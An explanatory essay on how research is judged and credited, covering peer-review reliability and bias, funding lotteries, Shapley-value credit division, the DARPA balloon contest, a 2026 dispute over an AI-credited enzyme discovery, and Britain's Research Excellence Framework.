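|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 2.17 | 1.94 |
| 9 | 2.38 | 2.01 |
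| No limit | 2.51 | 2.05 |

The first two extra judges help more than the next six. The last column assumes that the judges share half of their error variance, perhaps because they all trained in the same tradition. The funder then can't get past 2.05, however many judges it adds. Copies of a single AI reviewer would probably share even more of their errors.

### Do better scores lead to better research?

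The largest test of real panels comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's biggest funder of biomedical research. In a 2015 study, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the review scores of 137,215 of its main project grants, awarded between 1980 and 2008, with the papers, citations and patents that followed. Each score was a percentile that ranked the application against others before the same committee, with zero as the best.

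To test whether reviewers had done more than reward impressive CVs, they also compared applicants in the same field and year who had similar publication records, earlier grants and institutions. Among these applicants, a score about ten points worse was still associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer papers and 14 percent fewer patents. The difference was larger for exceptional work, with 22 percent fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1 percent of their year. Reviewers had apparently learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs.

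Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much less favourable conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile score of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in citations. If one grant is picked at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score only 54 percent of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17 percent produced no citations.

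The two results can both be right, partly because Li and Agha measured an average difference, while Fang and colleagues mainly asked how well a score predicts how a single grant will turn out. Citations vary so much between grants that a real average difference can be almost useless for comparing two of them. Even in the narrower group, each percentile point went with about 10 fewer citations.

The other reason is restricted range: scores can explain less when they are all similar. In the model with one judge, scores explain 50 percent of the variation in true value across all proposals, but only about 14 percent among the tenth with the highest scores. The judge's errors are as large in that tenth as elsewhere, but the proposals are closer together. Fang and colleagues removed the worst-scoring quarter of Li and Agha's grants, which nearly halved the spread of scores. Their comparison is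 still the relevant one for a funder that has already rejected the weak applications and must choose among the rest.

Even Li and Agha's sample has a restricted range, because it includes no rejected applications. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, object to this approach because a funder that sees results only for the work it chose cannot tell whether it should have chosen differently. The 2009 economic stimulus made a partial test possible by giving one NIH institute extra money. The institute funded 165 grants that it would normally have rejected, alongside 458 that had met the usual standard. The two groups had a similar citation impact per million dollars, although the comparison was too imprecise to show that they were equally good.

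Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied papers rejected by ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. ICLR publishes reviewers' scores for the papers it rejects, and many of these papers later appear elsewhere, so their citations can be compared. Wang took 10,625 rejected papers and asked which ones the conference should have added if it had had room for 10 percent more. The papers with the highest average scores later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than rejected papers drawn at random, so reviewers' scores helped predict citations even among rejected papers. But Wang could find later citations for only about 70 percent of the papers, and a finished paper is probably easier to judge than a plan for research.

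### Would another panel have agreed?

If random error is large, two reviewers of the same proposal should often disagree. Pier, Brauer and colleagues tested this in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018) by reproducing the NIH's procedure with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about the applications' quality in either the scores or the written comments. Reviewers also disagreed about how much a given number of weaknesses should lower an application's rating.

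Panel discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterward, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, while agreement between panels fell to −0.05. A funder that sees a united panel may therefore be too confident in the panel's choice.

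The narrow range of quality among the applications also affects these results. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH had eventually funded every application in the experiment, some at once and others after revision. Reviewers were therefore comparing good proposals with very good ones, where they disagree most. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed about funding for 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications, but for only 33 to 35 percent of the top-scoring ones.

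Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used a larger experiment, in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH applications. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in average scores that comes from consistent differences between proposals. Reliability was 0.2 with three reviewers, roughly the NIH's usual number, and reached 0.5 only with twelve. These estimates imply that the error variance of one reviewer's score is about twelve times the variance between proposals. If three reviewers scored each of 100 such proposals, the top-scored one would have an expected true value about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the truly best proposal. However, these applications had also all eventually won funding, and the reviewers never met to discuss them.

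Measured agreement is higher when the sample includes applications that failed. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders and found average reliability between 0.50 and 0.65, depending on the funder. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European Union programme, found high agreement among its experts. It seems that panels can separate weak proposals from strong ones, but that luck decides many of the choices between strong ones. In an Australian analysis that Wang summarises, 59 percent of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers.

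Hesselberg and colleagues also found that only about 3 percent of the disagreement came from stable differences between reviewers, so a funder would gain little by correcting for the ones who disagree most. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular application or had no cause they could identify. Clearer criteria might help a little.

Greater agreement among reviewers is not always an improvement, either. In the experiment that Forscher and colleagues used, reviewers agreed most about the applicant and least about the significance and innovation of the research. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers counted the applicant's earlier papers and grants. Reviewers who do this will agree whether or not the proposal is good.

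### New ideas and familiar fields

The best experiment on what reviewers favour is in Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues' *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They ran a real grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned proposals to evaluators, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Random assignment matters because organisers normally send proposals to people who know the subject, so a low score could reflect the reviewer or the proposal. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the faults.

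Most novel projects fail, so a low score for a novel proposal may be right. But Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that highly novel papers are also more likely to become major successes, so a funder that wants such successes has reason to worry about those low scores. The penalty for novelty may be weaker for finished work, because editors can see whether a new idea worked, while a grant panel has to guess. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, found no strong link between a paper's novelty and reviewers' recommendations.

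Averaging reviewers' scores may add to the problem. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that novel ideas are less likely to earn consistently high ratings, so they tend to lose when an agency ranks proposals by a simple average. Reviewers of renewals may also be conservative. Wang cites research by Pierre Azoulay and Wesley Greenblatt in which NIH reviewers appeared to penalise scientists who had changed direction.

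In a 2017 paper on the NIH, Danielle Li studied a different preference, for work in a reviewer's own area. She treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's earlier work. She compared applicants whose close reviewers were permanent members of the committee with applicants whose close reviewers were temporary and had less influence. Reviewers favoured applicants in their own area, but they were also better at judging the quality of those applicants' work. On balance, the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. A funder that excluded everyone with an interest in the field would probably choose worse projects.

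Li's finding seems to contradict the low scores that Boudreau's evaluators gave to work near their own. The settings may explain the difference, since Boudreau's evaluators scored proposals alone, whereas Li's reviewers sat on committees where supporting a proposal could bring money to their own field. An expert can judge a colleague's proposal harshly and still prefer it to one from another field.

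Reviewers also favour applicants who share their nationality, and this bias has no comparable benefit. In *Homophily in grant evaluations*, Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub (2026) analysed 37,073 applications to the European Research Council, a large funder of basic research. They compared the scores that different reviewers gave the same application, adjusting for how generous each reviewer was. Reviewers who shared both the applicant's citizenship and country of work scored the project 0.16 points higher on a five-point scale at the first stage. Sharing the applicant's sex added only about 0.02 points.

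Reviewers gave more top marks to applicants from their own country but no more bottom marks. Favouritism is a likelier explanation than better knowledge of scientists at home, which should also have made reviewers readier to give the weak ones very low scores. About four panel members score each application, so one compatriot raises the average by about 0.04 points. That matters only for applications close to the funding line, but a competitive scheme has many of those.

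### Famous names and prizewinners

At the American fairs that Khan studied, richer exhibitors won more medals. In science, a famous name can have a similar effect. Jürgen Huber and colleagues at the University of Innsbruck tested this with an economics paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and his little-known former student Sabiou Inoua. According to *Pandora's Box*, an article on peer review, they invited 3,300 researchers to review the paper. When the invitation named only Smith, 38.5 percent accepted, compared with 28.5 percent when it named only Inoua.

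Huber and colleagues then took reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named no author, and randomly gave each one of three versions of the same paper. About 23 percent recommended rejection when they saw only Smith's name, 48 percent when they saw no name, and 65 percent when they saw only Inoua's. A difference this large is hard to justify, even though a laureate's name might reasonably reassure a reviewer who cannot check every step. The experiment used a single paper and an unusually famous author, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

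An award can create status. Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang measured this effect in a 2014 study of scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, had appointed as investigators. They counted citations to papers the scientists had published before the appointment, because the appointment could not have changed the quality of those papers. After the appointment, these papers gained slightly more citations than similar papers by other scientists, but only for a short time. The effect was larger for scientists who had been less well known and for papers whose quality was harder to judge.

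Small advantages can still accumulate if one committee relies on the decisions of another. Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi (2018) studied the winners of more than 3,000 scientific prizes over a century. The number of prizes had grown rapidly, but a fairly small group won a large share of them. About 64 percent of the winners had won at least two prizes, and about 14 percent had won five or more. Scientists with prizewinning advisers or co-authors were more likely to win several.

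These patterns do not prove favouritism. Excellent scientists should win more than one prize, and they may teach well and attract the best students. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman found that 48 of the 92 laureates who had done their prizewinning work in the United States by 1972 had once worked under older laureates. Training, selection and influence could each have contributed. To separate these effects, a committee would need to compare candidates whose work is equally good but whose connections differ, and it usually has no independent measure of quality.

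Historians can examine who nominated whom for the Nobel Prizes once the records become public after fifty years. Elisabeth Crawford found that scientists in Germany and the Allied countries nominated one another much less after the First World War began. In a 2019 network analysis of the nominations, Riccardo Gallotti and Manlio De Domenico found that nominators tended to favour people from their own country, and that a nominator's reputation seemed to help a candidate win. Influential nominators may have been better at recognising important work, so part of that advantage could be deserved.

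Women have won fewer prizes than their numbers in science would predict. Per Lunnemann, Mogens Jensen and Liselotte Jauffred (2019) compared the sex of Nobel laureates with the proportion of women working in the same fields, and concluded that chance was very unlikely to explain the shortfall. The gap has narrowed in other prizes. Lokman Meho found that women's share of 141 leading international research awards rose from 6 percent in 2001–2005 to 19 percent in 2016–2020, which was still low compared with the number of female full professors.

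Such counts cannot show at which stage women lost out. Nominators may overlook them, committees may pass over those who are nominated, or colleagues may already have received the credit for their work. A lack of nominations is not always the obstacle. Lise Meitner, who helped to explain nuclear fission, received more than forty nominations, but Otto Hahn alone won the 1944 chemistry prize for its discovery.

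### Hiding the applicant's name

The obvious remedy for status bias is to hide authors' names from reviewers. The best test was at a 2017 computer-science conference, where Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin gave each paper to two reviewers who could see the names and two who could not. Seeing a famous author's name raised the odds of a favourable recommendation by about 63 percent. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer-science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference published less at those where reviewers could see names. This is weaker evidence, because conferences that hide names may differ in other ways.

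The NIH ran an experiment with 1,200 grant applications from Black and white scientists. Richard Nakamura and colleagues reported in 2021 that removing identifying details cut the gap between the two groups' scores by about half, because white scientists' applications scored worse while Black scientists' scores did not change. Reviewers could still guess some applicants' identities. Blinding also hides an applicant's track record, which can help reviewers judge whether the work will get done.

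Blinding can do little for recognition prizes. A Nobel committee has to decide who made a discovery, and everyone in the field already knows the candidates. A committee can still widen its list of nominators or require members to withdraw when they know a candidate well. Li's results imply that requiring withdrawal has a drawback, because the members who withdraw may also be the ones who understand the work.

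### Giving scientists more time

A funder can also reduce the number of judgements that matter. Scientists who have to show results every three or four years have good reason to avoid projects that could fail. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared the NIH's ordinary project grants with HHMI appointments. HHMI funds people instead of specific projects, appoints them for five years, is lenient at the first renewal, and gives those it drops time to wind down their laboratories.

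Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, and adjusted for their earlier records. The HHMI investigators published 39 percent more papers and nearly twice as many papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also took up new subjects more often and had more failures, measured against their own earlier work. One would expect more failures if the scheme encouraged people to take risks.

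HHMI did not choose its investigators at random and may have picked people who were about to do outstanding work. It also funded them generously, so longer terms may explain only part of their success. Status is a less convincing explanation, because Azoulay, Stuart and Wang found that an HHMI appointment raised citations to existing papers only slightly and briefly. Wang calls the HHMI case the clearest evidence that a funding rule can raise the rate of exceptional work, but it covers only a small elite. A funder that gave every applicant five years of freedom might see much smaller gains, and it would still have to decide whom to trust at the start.

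### Drawing lots

If panels cannot rank strong proposals reliably, a funder could use a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject the weak proposals and chance decides among the rest. Some versions fund the best proposals outright and draw lots only for the middle group. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* identifies New Zealand's Health Research Council as the first major funder to adopt a partial lottery, in 2013. Fang and colleagues suggest that the NIH could identify the top 20 percent of applications and draw lots among them. The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026) argues that a lottery saves time and that luck has always decided some awards.

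The noise model gives a rough estimate of how much value a partial lottery would lose. Suppose a funder can support ten of 100 proposals, and its panel scores have a reliability of 0.2. The ten proposals with the highest scores will have an average true value about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean of all 100. If the funder instead draws ten at random from the top twenty, that figure falls to about 0.6. This modest loss grows as the panel becomes more reliable, and the lottery has to make up for it by saving time, reducing bias or encouraging bolder applications.

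*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that if a lottery gives every proposal above a threshold the same chance, a clearly better proposal can lose to one that barely qualified. A funder can prevent this unfairness by drawing lots only among proposals whose scores are too close to separate.

The most detailed recent results come from a German foundation that funds new ideas in university teaching and holds a lottery before expert review. In 2024 applicants submitted summaries of up to 1,500 characters, and the foundation drew 500 of the 5,792 eligible entries. Those 500 applicants could submit full proposals, and the foundation funded 152 projects after review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the process used €4.2 million of people's time, compared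 with €13.1 million if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so. The women's share of awards rose from 38 percent in 2022, before the lottery, to about 47 percent in each of the next two years.

The saving is plausible, because most of the cost of a grant competition is the time that losing applicants spend on their proposals. The evidence on women is weaker. In 2022 the foundation had accepted applications first-come, first-served, which may have put off people with less free time, so the increase might come from dropping that rule and not from the lottery. Luebber and colleagues also did not measure how well the funded projects turned out. Another drawback of an early lottery is that the best idea among the 5,792 had only about one chance in twelve of reaching a reviewer.

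The Volkswagen Foundation, which drew lots after a first review, reports a similar change. Women submitted one in six of the proposals it approved before 2017 and one in four of those it approved under the partial lottery. The later figure matched their share of applicants. Bias towards men in the earlier panels would explain the rise, but the foundation's figures again compare different years.

In Wang's 2026 results, choosing among the rejected conference papers by average score clearly beat choosing at random, which is a reason not to draw lots too widely. Most funders' lotteries cover a narrower group of proposals, where scores are less informative, so the loss from choosing at random should be smaller.

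Wang also tested the idea of a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used such a rule since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Supporters hope that a lone enthusiast will spot what the average score misses. Wang ranked the rejected papers by the gap between their highest and second-highest scores, after adjusting for the average. At the 10 percent budget, the chosen papers were cited about as much as papers drawn at random. This does not rule out golden tickets, because a reviewer who has only one may use it more carefully than they would give a high score. Wang also measured average citations rather than the rare breakthroughs that supporters hope for.

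Lotteries could also help funders find out how good their panels are. If a funder draws lots among proposals with a wide range of scores, it can later check whether the higher-scoring winners did better work. The NIH studies are limited because they cover a narrower range of scores. The funder would have to include some proposals it would normally reject, and a few of these would take money from better ones, but it would learn how such proposals turn out.

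## Who gets the credit when many people contributed?

Few people would accept drawing lots as a way to decide who made a discovery, though it may be a fair way to choose between two strong proposals. Judges who agree on what a discovery is worth may still have to divide the credit among hundreds of people. The Nobel committees simplify the task by naming at most three.

### The rule of three

Alfred Nobel's will left each science prize to "the person" who had made the most important discovery. In 1898 some of his relatives gave up their claims to the estate on condition, among others, that no prize could be split more than three ways, a rule that is still in the Nobel Foundation's statutes. Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman shared the physics prize as early as 1902, according to Scientific American. By 2023, 70 of the 117 physics prizes had each gone to two or three people.

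The statutes also let each awarding body decide whether to give its prize to an institution. The Norwegian committee has often given the peace prize to organisations, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences has never awarded the physics or chemistry prize to one. So when a large collaboration goes without a Nobel Prize, that is partly the Academy's choice.

At most three people can share a Nobel Prize in physics, but six physicists in three groups published the theory of how particles acquire mass in 1964: François Englert and Robert Brout in Brussels, then Peter Higgs in Edinburgh, then Gerald Guralnik, Carl Hagen and Tom Kibble in London. The American Physical Society gave all six a prize in 2010. Brout had died by 2013, when the Nobel committee chose Englert and Higgs and left the third place empty. The committee's records are still secret, but it would have been hard to justify picking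 only one of the London group. The citation mentioned the CERN experiments that found the predicted particle, but the thousands of physicists who worked on them received no share of the prize.

The detection of gravitational waves, ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory of gravity, raised the same problem. LIGO, a pair of American detectors, first recorded them in September 2015, and the paper announcing the result had about a thousand authors. Rainer Weiss, Kip Thorne and Ronald Drever had founded the project, and they shared several major prizes in 2016. But Barry Barish had taken over the struggling project in 1994 and got the detectors built, so there were four strong candidates until Drever died in March 2017. That October the Academy gave half the Nobel Prize to Weiss and a quarter each to Barish and Thorne. If Drever had lived, the committee would have had to leave out one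 of the four or honour the whole collaboration.

In 2016 a different prize, a special Breakthrough Prize of $3 million, paid everyone. LIGO's three founders shared $1 million, and 1,012 other contributors split the rest equally, receiving a little under $2,000 each. Equal shares are simple, but they ignore how much each person did. The Nobel rule at least keeps the award prestigious, and researchers seem to care more about recognition than cash. A prize with a thousand winners will not make many of them well known, even though the money is easy to divide.

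### Marginal contribution and the Shapley value

To divide credit by contribution, a judge could ask what would have been missing without each person. Suppose A has an insight that nobody else would have had, and either B or C can turn it into a working method. The method is worth 1, and anything less is worth nothing.

A person's marginal contribution is the value of what everyone produced minus the value of what the others would have produced without them. Without A there is no method, so A's marginal contribution is 1. B and C could each have finished the job without the other, so their marginal contributions are both 0. B therefore gets nothing, even if B did all the work of building the method.

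The three figures happen to add up to 1, but marginal contributions often do not. Without C, A and B would each have a marginal contribution of 1, as Mullis and the Cetus team roughly did. A sponsor who paid each person their marginal contribution would then owe 2 from a budget of 1. If two people could each have done the whole job alone, the sponsor would owe them nothing.

In 1953, the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing credit in which the shares always add up to the total value the group creates. Contributors are assumed to join one at a time, and each gets credit for the value they add by joining. A person's Shapley value is their average credit over every possible order of joining.

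| Order of joining | Who completes the method |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the method in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so A receives 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. For *n* contributors, person *i* receives

*φᵢ* = Σ [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every group *S* that leaves out *i*, *s* is the size of the group, and *v*(*S*) is the value the group could produce alone. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

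Shapley proved that his rule for dividing credit is the only one that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the whole, interchangeable people get equal shares, someone who never adds anything gets nothing, and a person's credit for two separate projects is the sum of the credit for each. These conditions are hard to object to, but each person's share still depends on whom the judge counts as a contributor.

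The 1964 papers show how much the split depends on whom the judge counts as a contributor. Any one of the three groups could have produced the theory without the others, so each group's marginal contribution was close to zero. If the judge treats the groups as the contributors, the Shapley value gives each of them a third. If the judge instead counts six people and assumes that each paper needed all its authors, Higgs gets 58 percent, only because he worked alone, while Englert and Brout get 13 percent each and the London three get 5 percent each.

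Contributors can exploit this. A could split the insight into two indispensable halves and present them as if they came from different contributors, or B could keep a technique secret so that C cannot finish the job. The table shows what each trick would earn.

| Situation | Marginal contribution of A, B, C | Shapley value of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| A poses as two contributors | 2, 0, 0 | 5/6, 1/12, 1/12 |
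| B keeps the technique from C | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

Any scheme that divides money among software projects, as Deep Funding does, needs safeguards against the first trick, because a developer can easily split one package into two. The second trick is probably the greater danger in science. Either rule would have given Brock a reason to keep his bacteria out of a public collection.

The larger difficulty is finding the values to put into the formula, which needs one for every group the contributors could form. Ten people can form 1,023 groups, and for LIGO's contributors the number of groups has more than 300 digits. A computer can sample random orders in which people join instead of trying them all. But somebody still has to estimate what each sampled group would have achieved, and for a discovery that happened once, those estimates are guesses.

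### Letting the field decide

In 2014 Hua-Wei Shen and Albert-László Barabási proposed a method that needs no such guesses. It infers from later citations whom a field associates with a joint paper. The method finds every later paper that cites the joint one and counts how often those papers also cite each author's other work. An author's credit is

Σ (author's share of paper *j*) × (number of later papers that cite *j* together with the joint paper),

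where the sum includes the joint paper itself and co-authors have equal shares of each paper.

Suppose ten later papers cite a paper by A and B. Six of them also cite a paper that A wrote alone, and two cite one that B wrote alone. A and B each get 5 for the joint paper, which is half of its ten citations. Adding the citations to their solo papers gives A 5 + 6 = 11 and B 5 + 2 = 7, so A receives 61 percent of the credit. The order of names on the joint paper makes no difference.

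Shen and Barabási tested the method on 63 prizewinning papers with several authors, and in 51 of them it gave the most credit to the authors who had won the Nobel Prize. This is impressive for a calculation that doesn't use the papers' content. But it shows only agreement with Nobel committees, which read the same literature and may share its mistakes.

The method rewards people who stay in a field and keep publishing there. Douglas Prasher isolated the gene for a glowing jellyfish protein and gave copies to Martin Chalfie and Roger Tsien, who helped turn the protein into a standard tool for watching living cells. Prasher then ran out of funding and left the subject, having published little else on the protein that later papers could cite. When Chalfie, Tsien and Osamu Shimomura won the 2008 chemistry prize for the protein, Prasher was driving a courtesy van for a car dealer in Alabama. Chalfie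 said afterwards that the committee could easily have chosen Prasher instead of him.

It is also easy to manipulate. An author can write follow-up papers and cite them alongside the joint one, or split one follow-up into two. If A's solo paper had appeared as two papers and the same six authors had cited both, A's credit would rise to 17 and A's share to 71 percent, without any new research.

### Paying everyone along the chain

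In December 2009 a contest tested a rule that promised helpers a share of the prize in advance. DARPA, the US military's research agency, placed ten red weather balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won in 8 hours and 52 minutes, completing a task that one intelligence analyst had called impossible by conventional methods.

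According to *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010), the team set aside $4,000 for each balloon. It promised $2,000 to the finder, $1,000 to whoever had recruited the finder, $500 to whoever had recruited that person, and so on up the chain. Because the amount halved at each step, the payments for one balloon could never exceed $4,000, however long the chain.

If the team had paid only finders, anyone who told a friend about the contest would have created a competitor for themselves. Under the halving rule, people also earned money when someone they had recruited found a balloon. The finder's $2,000 did not depend on the length of the chain, so nobody gained by cutting out the person who had invited them. The team recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours. One chain was 14 levels deep, and one person's invitation led directly or indirectly to a group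 of about 600.

The team's success is only modest evidence for the payment rule. A team from Georgia Tech promised to give its winnings to charity and still found nine balloons, so paying recruiters was not the only way to get people to help. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (2019) describes a later attempt to use similar rewards to find ideas instead of balloons. The organisers hoped people would pass the contest on to distant acquaintances who might know someone with an idea. Referred members were more likely than others to submit good proposals, but people who responded to a referral may have been keener to begin with.

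People can also exploit the halving rule by using false identities. Someone who finds a balloon can recruit a made-up person and report the balloon under that name. They then collect both the $2,000 finder's payment and the $1,000 recruiter's payment, while the real recruiter's payment falls from $1,000 to $500. With enough false names, the finder can take almost the whole $4,000. Pickard and colleagues found no sign that anyone had succeeded in doing this, perhaps because the contest ended so quickly.

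A research funder would find the rule hard to copy. The MIT team gave each participant a personal link, so it knew who had recruited whom, and anyone could check whether a balloon was where the finder said. Scientists get ideas from conversations, talks and half-remembered papers, and nobody records who influenced whom. The rule also didn't measure contributions. It paid a recruiter half as much as the finder whether the recruiter had spent a day persuading people or a minute forwarding a link.

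### The CRISPR-like system

AI systems can make it harder to trace who contributed what. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. It contains a long row of repeated DNA that resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that became a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with finding the system "autonomously", with only "high-level direction" from scientists.

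According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours collecting more than 200,000 enzymes that write DNA from RNA, picking out 3,500 candidate systems and writing reports on 20. Human scientists then did the laboratory work and showed that the virus copies the repeats in the DNA pattern into short pieces of RNA. By mid-October, nobody knew what the system was for or whether it could edit genes.

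Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this work but had discussed it with Claude. Mestre told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that Claude could also read some of his project files and work messages, and that both groups had found the same genes in the same viruses (Sabah, *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası*, 2026). He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026).

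Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately copying him, and he said he could not show that Claude had used his work. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the announcement suggested. Anthropic replied in a New York Times story that the Irish Times republished as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The company said that it knew of no earlier published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biology team could not read them.

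How much the agents did alone depends partly on the stage of the work. According to Anthropic's technical report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), the first search ran "without human intervention", but the report's authors directed the later analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Mestre objects that even the first search was narrow and used data that experts had prepared. He would call the result AI-assisted science even if Claude had reached it without help from his team's work.

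In the example of A, B and C, the shares depend heavily on the disputed facts. Here A is the earlier researchers who built the DNA databases and identified the enzyme, B is the Copenhagen team, and C is Claude and the people who set up its search. If B and C noticed the repeats independently, each has a Shapley value of 1/6 for that step. If C noticed them only because of B's unpublished work, B's share rises to 1/2 and C's falls to zero, though C would still deserve credit for the laboratory tests and for publishing first. Dated drafts could establish when the Copenhagen team saw the repeats. Only Anthropic's records could show whether anything from those drafts reached the model, and outsiders have not been able to examine those records.

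## What happens when funders score research for its benefit to society?

A government that pays for university research has to judge thousands of projects at once, most of which will never come before a prize committee. Britain has tried to do this since 2014 through the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment held every seven or eight years. The results help public funding bodies share out about £2 billion a year, according to REF 2029 (2026), the team that runs the next round. A quarter of the overall score depends on what the research has done for people outside universities.

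### How the British system works

Universities describe these benefits in impact case studies of up to 2,200 words. The REF 2029 guidance (2025) defines impact as an effect, change or benefit "beyond academia", for example to the economy, culture, public policy, health or the environment. The definition includes preventing harm but excludes helping other researchers, because the panels assess contributions to knowledge separately.

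The university must show that its research made a "distinct and material contribution", meaning that without the research the benefit would not have happened or would have been much smaller. If the panel disagrees, the case study gets the lowest grade and earns nothing. When several universities contributed to the same benefit, each can claim it without dividing the credit. When a researcher changes jobs, the old university keeps the credit.

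For the 2029 exercise, the benefit must have occurred between August 2020 and July 2028, and the research must date from 2008 or later. Benefits expected after July 2028 do not count, however likely they are. The longest possible delay is therefore about twenty and a half years, which is much longer than a three-year citation count allows but would still have been too short for the Yellowstone bacterium. A window of that length that opened in January 1966 would have closed in July 1986, when hardly anyone outside Cetus was using PCR. A university can earn money more than once from the same research, because it may resubmit a case study from 2014 or 2021 if the benefit has continued.

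A department with 20 to 40 researchers must submit three case studies, and one with 120 to 170 must submit seven. It picks its strongest examples, which may not be typical of its work. Panels of academics and "research users", such as doctors, civil servants and company managers, then score the case studies. The 2021 panels had 900 academics and 220 research users, according to REF 2021. Panel members judge from the text alone and do not follow up references. The REF team audits the outside evidence for only some of the case studies.

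The panel gives one grade for a benefit's reach (roughly, how widely people felt it) and significance (how much difference it made). REF 2014 defined four stars as "outstanding" impacts, three as "very considerable" and two as "considerable". Only work with three or four stars earns money, according to Birmingham City University's *How REF is measured*. In England, four-star work has earned four times as much as three-star work.

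Impact counted for 20 percent of the overall REF score in 2014 and 25 percent in 2021. Loughborough University's *REF 2029 Update* lists the 2029 weights as 55 percent for contributions to knowledge, 25 percent for engagement and impact, and 20 percent for strategy, people and research environment. Universities no longer have to show that the research behind a case study was of two-star quality, and the smallest departments may submit one case study instead of two. The REF team published the final rules in November 2026. They run to about 531 pages, leave judgements of quality to people, and allow AI only for internal administration, according to *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (Roberts, 2026).

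### Cost, scores and storytelling

The 2021 exercise cost an estimated £471 million, including £430 million that universities spent on preparations, according to *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published*, a summary from UKRI, the national research funding agency. The total was 3 to 4 percent of the funding allocated using the results, compared with about 12 percent for project grants. Times Higher Education reports that universities spent £141 million preparing the impact submissions, or about £21,000 for each of the 6,781 case studies. When evaluators surveyed universities, 21 percent rated the exercise good value for money, 58 percent moderate and 21 percent low.

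A university has good reason to spend that much. Fast Track Impact's *How much are REF2021 4\* impact case studies and 4\* outputs worth?* estimates that a four-star case study in medicine, science or engineering typically earned about £110,000 in 2023–24, or £880,000 over eight years if funding stays level. If three stars earn a quarter as much, raising a case study from three stars to four is worth about £660,000. But the funding bodies share out a fixed budget, so when one university earns more by describing the same benefit more persuasively, others get less and the public gains nothing.

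About half of the impact that panels scored in 2021 received four stars, and more than a third received three, so the scores show little about how much the best cases differ. A vaccine that saved a million lives and a treatment that helped a few thousand patients could both get four stars and earn similar sums. A department of 30 researchers with ten outstanding examples could submit only three. High scores are also to be expected because universities chose which case studies to submit, about one for every eleven researchers. The results therefore provide some evidence about the best case studies from British research but very little about its average benefit.

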